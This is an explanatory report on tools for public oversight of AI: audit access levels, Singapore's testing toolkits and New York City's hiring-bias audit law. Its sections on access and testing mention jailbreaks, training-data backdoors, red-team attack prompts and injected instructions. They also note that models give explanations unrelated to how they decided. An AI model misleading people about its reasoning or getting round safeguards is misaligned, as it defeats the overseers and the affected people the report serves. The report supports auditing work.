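# Verification, transparency and auditing tools for public oversight of AI

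## What overseers need to know and what access they have

Public oversight of AI means finding out, from outside the team that built an AI system, what the system does and whether its maker describes it truthfully. The overseers are regulators, audit offices, courts, customers, journalists, researchers and the people about whom a system makes decisions. Most of them start with very little information. The developer holds the software, the data and the test results, and it has reasons to keep them private. Some of these reasons are good, such as protecting trade secrets and users' privacy, or preventing a thief from misusing a powerful model. Verification, transparency and auditing tools are technical means of giving overseers more information. They include public registers of algorithms, software for testing models, labels on AI-made images and cryptographic proofs about models whose owners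 keep them secret.

AI companies had published many ethics principles that outsiders could not check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) therefore focused on verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can count for or against. It grouped the ways to check such claims into institutional ones such as outside audits, software ones such as audit trails, and hardware ones such as precise measurement of computing power.

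### Five overseers, five questions

Overseers need to know different things about an AI system. A regulator may have to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident, to take an example from Brundage and colleagues. A state audit office, which checks how government spends money and applies the law, might examine the software a tax authority uses to pick returns for inspection, and then has to tell parliament whether the software works and is used lawfully. A hospital that buys a system for drafting clinical notes wants to know that patient records stay private and that the version it tried months ago is still the one running.

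Journalists tend to start from a suspicion of harm. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, audited COMPAS for racial bias. US courts use COMPAS to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats ProPublica's work as a standard example of an AI audit. If an automated system refuses someone housing benefit, she needs only the reason for that decision, in a form she can contest. In the European Union, she may have a right to an explanation and, depending on what it shows, to a remedy, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

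Between them, these people ask five questions:

1. Which AI systems are in use, and who uses them?
2. What did the makers build them from: which data, how much computing power, whose models?
3. How do the systems behave?
4. What harm have they done?
5. Is a particular claim about a system true?

The answers overseers need depend on one another. Nobody can test a system without knowing it exists, and someone who suspects harm will struggle to prove it if nobody kept records.

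### Models, weights, training and agents

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its outputs depend on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour as rules, so a person can have access to all of a model's weights and still not know what it will do. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training, which developers use, for example, to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The product that customers use usually includes other parts besides the model, such as filters that screen inputs and outputs. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or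 a command line. Overseers need to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote, so they need the transcript, which is the full record of instructions, messages, tool calls and results.

### Evaluation, audit, verification and transparency

People use these four words loosely, but the differences between them matter. Suppose a developer says its model refuses requests for help making chemical weapons.

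An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do under stated conditions. Here an evaluator might send the model 2,000 such requests, some blunt, some framed as fiction or translated into another language, and count the refusals. A 99 percent refusal rate would describe one version of the model on one set of requests, and deciding whether that rate is good enough would require a separate judgment.

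An audit assesses a system or organisation against a stated standard, and is done by someone independent of those who built it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes auditing as weighing evidence against a claim, a scope and criteria. Test results are one kind of evidence, alongside logs, documents and development records. For the chemical-weapons claim, the auditor has to determine whether the scope is the bare model or the model with its filters, and what refusal rate would satisfy the standard. Some companies also have their own staff carry out "internal audits". These can improve a product, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders seldom see the results and do not regard them as independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues likewise hold in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that in-house audit departments cannot give credible assurance on their own.

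Verification is checking that a claim is true without relying on the word of whoever made it. If the developer has published the 99 percent figure, the verifier checks that the test took place, that it gave this result, and that customers get the model the developer tested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses training data to distinguish verification from assessment: finding out what data a model learned from is assessment, while confirming or refuting a claim that it learned from a given dataset is verification. The weakness of verification is that it covers only the claim itself, so a verifier could confirm that the model refused 99 percent of 2,000 requests even if those requests were very easy.

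Transparency is the availability of information to outsiders. For example, a developer might publish a report with its test method, its refusal rate and some of the failures. Readers still have to trust the developer, although critics can try to disprove a specific published figure. A company can also be audited without being transparent to the public, by opening confidential records to an auditor and publishing none of them. Brundage and colleagues think this will often be the right arrangement, because many details about safety and security are sensitive and take an expert to interpret.

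### What black-box access can establish

What an overseer can find out about a system depends heavily on her access to it. With black-box access, she can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough for some purposes. For example, if the model gives her a single usable recipe for a nerve agent, that disproves the claim that it always refuses such requests.

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so testers rely on hunches about which ones to try. They are liable to miss jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get round a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted through the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the outcome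 also depends on the tester's skill at drawing out what a model can do, so a tester who lacks that skill may report no problems even when the model is unsafe.

An auditor testing a system from outside cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if some customers get the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model why it made a decision doesn't help much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their decisions. A person refused a benefit may therefore receive a fluent explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

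*Black-box access is insufficient* takes a strong position, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the strengths of black-box testing. Such testing yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, works on any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This second paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and holds that those who want more should say in which contexts they need it. The two positions are closer than they look, since black-box access can be necessary but insufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* seems too confident, though, in holding that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only for the version tested, and Reuel and colleagues observe that developers update large commercial models continually,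 often replacing the earlier version without notice.

### What white-box access adds

White-box access is the ability to inspect and run a model's internals, including its weights. Casper and colleagues describe three things an auditor can do with this access.

An auditor who has a model's weights can search for failures systematically. She can compute gradients, which show how the output would change if she altered each part of the input slightly, and use them to find an input that makes the model fail. This is easy with images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. With language models, auditors instead use gradients to choose which words to swap, or they disturb the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Such searches often produce gibberish-looking strings that a human tester would almost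 never think to try.

White-box auditors can also examine what a model represents internally. The paper's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the opinions of whoever is using it. A black-box tester can only compare the answers that self-described conservatives and liberals receive. A white-box auditor can try to build a classifier that guesses the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander along political lines. This inference is only as good as the classifier, and the paper calls these methods imperfect, but they provide some evidence that a fault is absent, which queries alone can hardly supply.

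The auditor can also fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training, so an auditor who does this to the chemical-weapons model learns whether the developer removed the dangerous knowledge or only taught the model to withhold it. The difference matters if the weights leak or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, such as being able to see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term differently, for the position of a company that runs someone else's model and so has the logs, the prompts and the record of an agent's tool calls, but not the weights.

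### Documents, staff and training records

To learn how a model was developed, an overseer also needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access: source code, documentation, training data, details of deployment and the findings of the developer's own tests. This is separate from white-box access, since an overseer could have the full weights without being able to examine the training data, or have every document without being able to run a single test on the model. When a company publishes its model's weights, for example, anyone can inspect the model, but the training data may remain secret.

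Records help an auditor decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from one narrow group, she knows which biases to look for first. Records also let her trace a fault to the decision that caused it and see how the developer responded when its own tests found problems. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues extended the list to incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and staff interviews. They also included versions of the model without safeguards, which auditors need to judge the worst case.

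Developers choose which records to hand over, so an auditor can read everything provided without knowing what is missing. As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, which means tracking how a company used its computing power. A large unexplained quantity would suggest that there is a model the auditors never saw. They concede that this is technically hard to do well. They also want auditors to sample logs at random and offer employees protected channels for whistleblowing. Because auditors' access varies so much between audits, they propose giving each audit an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence it supports.

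### Who gets which access

In practice, the people with the most reason to doubt a developer have the least access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, after an incident the model's owner typically has white-box access, the company that deployed the model has its logs, and an outside regulator has only inputs, outputs and whatever the others agree to share. However, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that never comes up in controlled tests.

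Harack wrote in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that developers generally still gave evaluators only black-box access. Developers usually cite security, which is a serious concern, but auditors can examine a model's internals without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which an auditor can run any procedure on the developer's servers and receive the results. This "de facto white-box" access would permit all the techniques above and rule out only copying the weights. Designing such an interface is an open problem, because some results that look harmless would let a skilled auditor reconstruct the weights. The low-tech alternative is to bring auditors on site under confidentiality agreements, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Developers also have self-interested reasons to refuse deeper access, since it could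 expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. Readers of any audit should therefore first check what access the auditor had.

### A map of the technical needs

Access is one of six capacities in the map that Reuel and colleagues drew of the technical work that governing AI requires.

| Capacity | What it covers | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what systems can do, their risks and their effects on society | Measuring how thorough an evaluation was |
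| Access | Letting outsiders reach models, data and computing power at an acceptable cost to privacy | Sharing records of real use without exposing the users |
| Verification | Checking claims about how a system was made and how it behaves | Confirming which dataset a model learned from |
| Security | Protecting systems against theft, tampering and misuse | Preventing theft of the weights |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into technical procedures and standards | Correcting a system after its release |
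| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects develop | Mapping the supply chain |

The paper considers each of the first four capacities in the table separately for four targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The problem changes with the target. Verification of computing power can mean confirming where a chip is, while verification of deployment includes confirming that an image came from an AI system. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring apply to the four targets as a whole.

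The map covers overseers' questions about behaviour, what goes into a model and the truth of claims well. It has less on which systems are in use, at least in government, because public-sector use of AI is outside its scope. It also acknowledges that many of the tools it lists are speculative and that some of the aims conflict. For example, broad access to a model makes it harder to secure, and a mechanism on a chip that shows a regulator who is training very large models could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work.

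## Ready-made audit toolkits and what auditors still lack

Universities, companies, charities and governments have published hundreds of tools that auditors can use to examine AI systems, and most are free. Some are programs that measure a model's errors, while others are checklists, guidebooks or databases of past harms. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper from 2025, draws on interviews with 35 audit practitioners and a survey of more than 400 tools. It argues that most tools are for evaluation, and that auditors get little help with the other work needed to hold anyone to account.

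### Seven stages of an audit

The survey sorts 435 tools by the stage of an audit in which they would be used. Suppose a tenants' group suspects that landlords' screening software turns people down unfairly. The group has to find out which software landlords are using and whom it harms, then decide what standard to hold it to, such as discrimination law. It needs evidence, either through whatever access the software company offers or by collecting data itself. Then it has to measure how the software treats different applicants, explain the result to people who aren't statisticians, and press for a change.

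| Stage | What the tools help with | Number of tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding harms | Choosing which systems and harms to investigate | 45 | AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm |
| Setting standards | Deciding what to judge the system against | 194 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | Using access that the system's owner provides | 13 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
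| Collecting data | Gathering evidence independently of the owner | 43 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Analysing performance | Measuring and explaining behaviour | 126 | Fairlearn, which compares results between groups |
| Communicating results | Presenting findings to a wider audience | 2 | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets |
| Advocacy | Organising people to demand a remedy | 14 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

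The numbers in the table add up to 437, presumably because one or two tools serve more than one stage. Tools for setting standards and analysing performance make up nearly three quarters of the total.

Most of the material on standards is text. An earlier version of the survey covered 390 tools, of which 75 were statements of principle or similar documents. Only 8 percent of the tools for setting standards contained any code or data. Some practitioners found this material too vague to use. The tenants' group, for example, can't work out from a commitment to fairness which applicants to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. Others complained that the checklists covered little besides fairness, so they had to assemble criteria for privacy and explainability themselves. Many publishers of these standards do not seem to have consulted auditors. The exceptions include several national audit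 offices, which wrote a catalogue of audit questions for their own work.

Software for analysing performance is more concrete, but auditors need data to use it. Fairlearn can compare a model's error rates across ethnic groups within minutes if the auditor has the model's decisions, the true outcomes and each person's ethnicity, but the tenants' group has none of these.

Tools for the earliest and latest stages are much scarcer. Incident databases help people find harms, but they mostly record harm that has already happened, often from second-hand reports, and seldom examine causes in depth. An outsider may not even know that a system exists, which is why several practitioners wanted a law requiring companies to disclose the AI systems they use. At the other end, the researchers found only two tools for communicating results. These counts alone are weak evidence of a shortage, since one good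 incident database may be more useful than fifty statements of principle. The interviews are better evidence because the practitioners described the same gaps from their own work.

Practitioners also wanted the people affected by a system to help decide what an audit looks for. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* describes one attempt at this, a free, open-source workbench that lets people without much background in AI audit an application for strengths and harms themselves. Some practitioners had reservations about participation in general, because companies can invite people to take part for show, without paying them or acting on what they report.

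### Why auditors build their own tools

Practitioners named access to data as one of their most common problems. Companies had built three quarters of the transparency infrastructure in the earlier version of the survey, so the firm being audited usually decides who gets access and on what terms. Firms often ask auditors to explain in advance what they intend to test, which gives the firms time to prepare. They can also raise the price of access. One practitioner complained that Reddit and Twitter had started charging heavily for automated access to their data, partly because AI developers were copying it to train models.

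Many outside auditors therefore collect evidence themselves. In a data donation project, volunteers share a record of what a platform showed them. The Markup, an American newsroom, built its Citizen Browser from scratch for this purpose. In a "sock puppet" audit, an automated browser poses as users with different profiles, and the auditor compares what each one sees. Other auditors file freedom of information requests. Auditors who copy data from websites with programs called scrapers usually have to write or adapt a scraper for each site and keep repairing it, because scrapers often break.

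The available funding for this work is small. According to Mozilla's 2023 announcement *Auditing AI*, the foundation gave eight open-source projects up to $50,000 each to build audit tools and support auditors. That is enough to start a tool but probably not to maintain it for long.

Some auditors would still collect data independently even if companies gave them more access. One journalist warned that inside access can be a trap, because the company controls what a visitor sees. Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access, but the two methods suit different questions. A scraper can show what a system does to people in everyday use, but an auditor needs the internals or the company's records to find out why. Another practitioner proposed, as a compromise, that the law require platforms to provide a standard interface, which researchers could use to vary a user's profile or location and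 compare the results.

### How Singapore's toolkit works

Singapore's government has tried to give companies a full set of tools covering both their procedures and their products. The tools come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation, which publishes the software.

The set has two main parts, AI Verify and Moonshot. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes AI Verify as a testing framework and a software toolkit, meant to help companies be more transparent about their AI systems. The framework is a checklist of processes based on 11 principles of AI governance, according to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Its recommendations include regularly testing systems for safety and possible harms, and testing them for bias. The software runs technical tests, and users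 can extend it with plugins, which consist of a testing algorithm and a widget that displays the result.

The Foundation has also published tables that match the checklist to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. These tables let a company reuse the same evidence for several frameworks. The checklist establishes that a company has certain procedures, but a company with good procedures can still release a bad product.

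Moonshot tests large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots) and applications built on them. IMDA announced it as an open beta on 31 May 2024, according to *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024), a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. To test a model from a large provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a user enters an API key, a kind of password that lets a program send requests to the model. To test an application on its own server, a company has to write a connector, which is short code that passes prompts to the application and returns the answers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's documentation for Moonshot.

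The user then chooses from Moonshot's ready-made tests or writes their own "recipes". According to the AI Verify Foundation, a recipe consists of a dataset of inputs with target answers, a metric, a grading scale and, optionally, a template for wording the prompts. A bank with a customer service chatbot might supply 500 questions about its fees and the correct answers. It could use the share of correct replies as its metric and give the top grade for 95 percent. Moonshot would put the questions to the chatbot, score the replies against the targets and turn the score into a grade.

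A fixed list of questions will miss problems that nobody thought to include, so Moonshot also supports red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They can write hostile prompts by hand or use attack modules, which generate the prompts with an algorithm or another language model.

AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot Primer* (2024) lists as a selling point that companies can run Moonshot on their own machines and control who sees the reports. Developers can also build it into the automated checks that run whenever they change their software. Local control suits a bank with confidential data, but an overseer sees the results only if the bank hands them over. Moonshot is at least open source, like Inspect, the British government's software for testing models. An auditor who doubts a report can repeat the test if the bank gives her the same questions and access to the same version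 of the chatbot.

### Lessons from testing real applications

IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how testing works under real conditions. More than 30 companies from a range of sectors tested applications in the pilot. In January 2026, IMDA published the first full version of the *Starter Kit* as voluntary guidance. It draws on lessons from the pilot, workshops, advice from two other government agencies and a public consultation in which more than 60 companies commented.

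Discussion of testing had mostly focused on models, but IMDA holds that applications deserve as much attention because they affect the public most directly. An application can be badly designed even if its model is safe. Besides its model and filters, the bank's chatbot has a system prompt (standing instructions from the bank) and often a retrieval component that looks up relevant documents before the model answers.

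IMDA recommends starting with output tests, which treat the application as a black box and check whether its answers are acceptable. If they aren't, component tests help find the part responsible.

| Risk | Output tests | Components to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Accuracy on the application's own subject; response to questions outside it | Document retrieval |
| Bias in decision making | Comparison of results across groups; changing one attribute of a case | Model, system prompt, input filters |
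| Undesirable content | Which kinds appear and how often; how easily users can elicit them; helpfulness | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | Which data leak and how often; how easily users can extract them; helpfulness | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Hostile instructions from the user; hostile instructions hidden in material the application reads | Input and output filters, system prompt |

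Some of these tests guard against a misleading pass on another test. For example, IMDA pairs the test for leaks of information, such as a customer's address, with a test for helpfulness, because a chatbot that refuses every question would pass the leakage test.

The two tests for bias also complement each other, so an auditor should want to see both results. If the bank used a language model to recommend loans, parity testing would compare how often it recommended them for men and for women. A gap might have a cause other than bias, such as a difference in income. Perturbation testing would change only the applicant's sex and check whether the recommendation changed. This isolates the effect of the stated attribute, but it could miss discrimination through a related factor, such as a career break.

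The toolkit offers less ready-made help with bias than with most other risks. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, which documents Moonshot's ready-made tests, does not include bias in decisions in its list of risks. IMDA also recommends no standard benchmark for it, on the grounds that each use has its own definition of fairness and its own facts that should influence a decision. It gives a similar reason for not recommending one for data leakage, since the secrets an application can leak depend on which data it can access. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves the hardest choices to the company whose system is being tested.

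IMDA defines baseline safety and reliability as meeting certain thresholds, which each organisation also sets for itself. It argues that no single baseline could suit every application, because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. That is clearly right, but an outsider can learn little from a statement that an application "achieved baseline safety" unless the company also discloses the threshold and the questions. A pass is evidence that the application met the company's own standard on the day of the test, but it doesn't certify that the application is safe. The evidence is stronger if an independent tester chose the questions.

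The *Starter Kit* mainly covers testing before release, although IMDA also calls for monitoring afterwards. It applies to applications that generate text, and IMDA leaves the new concerns about AI agents to later editions. Singapore has so far issued a separate governance framework for agents and, according to the AI Verify Foundation, added case studies from real organisations in May 2026. The framework offers guidance on managing the risks of agents, so an auditor would still need other software to test what an agent does over a long task.

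### Official lists of tools

Auditors need a way to choose between the hundreds of tools available. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the best-known official list, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which divides its entries into technical, procedural and educational tools. One addition in 2026 is an Irish organisation's AI inventory, which keeps one record per system and records how much autonomy each AI agent has and which tools it may use, according to the OECD listing.

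An official list can make a bad tool seem credible. In *Risky Analysis*, the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, warned governments and multilateral organisations that the AI governance tools they publish can create false confidence unless someone evaluates whether the tools are accurate and effective. A regulator who takes a fairness measure from an official list may well assume that an expert has checked it for her purpose. The Forum wants publishers to document each tool and the context it suits, to review and audit the tools, and to keep inappropriate or ineffective methods out of policy guidance.

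The OECD's selection method gives some grounds for this worry. Most of its technical tools are open-source projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and it takes those in the top 1 percent by stars and forks. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a copy that someone makes to develop the code further. Popularity is somewhat informative, because programmers tend to find and fix bugs in software that many of them use. But it doesn't show whether a measure of bias makes sense for decisions about loans or welfare, and the catalogue would help spread a popular measure that is unsuitable for them. The OECD also has ChatGPT fill in fields such as a tool's purpose and intended users, and the entries are then reviewed. The review may catch mistakes in the description, but it can't replace testing the tool.

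### Other languages and poorer countries

Most audit tools reflect the countries where they were made. Even in Singapore, local tests were unfinished when IMDA published the *Starter Kit* in January 2026. Moonshot already included a benchmark for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context, but IMDA was still developing equivalents for Singapore and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and pointed companies to two other datasets for Singapore in the meantime. Its benchmarks for factual knowledge about Singapore and the ASEAN region were also unfinished.

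This problem is worse in poorer countries. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Most testing takes place in English, which less than a fifth of the world's people speak, so faults in other languages can go unnoticed. A toxic-language test designed in the West may also miss the coded words that people use for hate speech elsewhere. These gaps matter because hate speech and disinformation that AI helped spread have fuelled violence in countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia.

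Translation alone doesn't solve this. The bias benchmark for question answering (BBQ) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about age, disability, race, religion and several other characteristics, but not caste, a common basis for discrimination in India. Dias describes how local evaluators adapted it. They went through the question templates by hand, removing some and adding others, and had people judge whether each one made sense in India. Then they translated the templates into seven Indian languages and had human translators check the results. They also had to devise new metrics before they could run the experiments. India has 22 official languages and more than 120 in total, so most were still untested.

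*Technical AI Governance in Practice* reaches a similar conclusion from benchmarks in six languages, which showed that language models' performance is fragile across languages. A safety result in English is therefore weak evidence of the same model's safety in Tamil or Swahili. An audit report should name the languages tested, just as it names the model version.

Cost is another obstacle. According to Dias, access to a closed model through its provider's interface can cost an evaluator thousands of dollars. Large tests also need computing power, but the United States has 75 percent of the world's clusters of AI chips and China another 15 percent, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models. Free software such as Moonshot removes one expense, but users must still pay for the model's answers and for people who can judge them.

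The survey of 435 tools has its own Western slant. The researchers searched mainly in English. They also tried other search engines, such as China's Baidu, and added regional keywords, but found no more tools. They think their method probably missed some. Auditors in Nairobi or Jakarta might have more tools available than the survey lists, although they would have trouble finding them.

Smaller countries have begun to share their experience with problems like scarce funding and talent, which Singapore and Rwanda collected in their *AI Playbook for Small States*. Dias recommends pooling resources and suggests that an easy place to start is organisational assurance, which checks how a company manages its AI. Such checks are presumably much cheaper than testing a model in seven languages, but they would not reveal that a chatbot treats people from lower castes worse. Detecting that requires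 test questions that someone still has to write.

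## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Singapore lets companies decide whether to test their AI products and who sees the results. New York City tried to take both decisions away from employers that use software to choose between job applicants. Since July 2023, the city has required these employers to commission a yearly audit of the software for race and sex bias and publish the results. It was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, as Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024).

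### What employers have to do

The duties come from the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and from rules the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote to implement it. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. A program that ranks CVs is a typical example.

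An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, although one of them normally pays for the audit. Before using the tool, the employer has to post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it also has to tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

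The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 40 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who move forward, so the rates are 0.40 and 0.30. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

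0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide whom to interview. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The auditor has to do this separately for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a gap that doesn't show up in the broader groups. The city's rules include an invented example in which an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

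US employers customarily compare the ratio with 0.80, under what is known as the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from federal anti-discrimination practice, where a lower ratio is a reason to investigate a hiring method for disparate impact, which means disadvantaging one group disproportionately, even unintentionally. Wright and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. The ratio alone can't prove discrimination or rule it out.

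Local Law 144 doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, and the employer in the example can keep using the software unchanged as long as it publishes the 0.75. Other laws still apply, so a rejected woman could cite the figure in a discrimination case. Illinois regulates the outcome directly. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions there has been a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

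### How chance moves the ratio

In the "culture fit" example, three of the four Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. Two of the four Pacific Islander women did, which gives them a ratio of 0.67. This difference of one applicant puts the women's ratio well below the four-fifths mark.

The problem persists in somewhat larger groups. If a perfectly fair tool gives every applicant a 40 percent chance of selection, and ten men and ten women apply, the sex selected less often will have a ratio below 0.80 about two thirds of the time. With 100 of each, this happens about one time in five, so the 0.75 above would be weak evidence of bias on its own. With 1,000 of each, it happens less than one time in 10,000. False alarms are more likely when an auditor compares many groups, because the group with the highest rate may just have been lucky, which lowers every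 other group's ratio.

A large sample can mislead in the opposite direction. If a tool selected 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,300 of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.825, which is above the 0.8 mark, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Auditors should therefore report both the ratio and the probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. The city's rules don't require them to report that probability.

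The rules let auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they justify the exclusion and publish the group's size and rate. But the reliability of a rate depends almost entirely on the number of people in the group, not their share of the total. The four Pacific Islander men are 2.4 percent of 168 applicants, so the auditor has to include them. In a sample of 100,000, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people for a reliable estimate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20 percent of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly those of indigenous groups.

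### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues studied how the law worked in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

| Employers | Number checked | Audits found | Notices found |
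|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study doesn't establish that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use hiring software, or may believe that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. It may never have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have kept a finished audit private or posted it where the students didn't look. Some employers may have sent their notices by email or post, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications. Only some of these explanations involve a violation. The public can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

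The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it says little about warehouses or restaurants.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.80. There is some evidence that employers withheld bad results, so the low number may not mean that hiring software in New York was mostly fair. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths mark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

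Employers have a good reason to withhold such results. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.70 would help the plaintiff. The law thus makes publication riskiest for the employers whose results the public most needs to see.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

Employers make the first judgment about whether the law applies to them. Under DCWP's rules, it applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Suppose two companies buy the same CV-scoring program. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight and two interviews 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30 percent and the interviews 35 percent each, so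 it doesn't. An applicant can't tell which company she is applying to, and testing the software wouldn't help her, because the difference is in how each company uses the score.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any system that reduces data about job seekers to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. They also want a common repository for audits. They acknowledge one advantage of the present definition, which is that it may encourage employers to rely less on software. One company told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Their definition still seems better for oversight, because an outsider could establish what a program produces much more easily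 than how much weight a hiring manager gives it.

### What data auditors get

An auditor can complete the required calculations without running the software. She needs only a table that shows each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and score or outcome. This is less than black-box access, because she can't submit test CVs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't stop employers from excluding some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as they disclose the exclusion.

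Most employers lease their hiring tools. Wright and colleagues report that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's systems and training data. An auditor who finds a low ratio may therefore be unable to find the cause.

The table may have gaps. Many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but they don't have to estimate how including them would change the result. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists data reliability among the problems in building software for these audits.

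The rules allow auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling makes the groups larger, which reduces the effect of chance, but good results at some companies can mask a bad result at another. If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data and must explain where it came from. The rules do not define "statistically significant".

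### Whether the ratio measures discrimination

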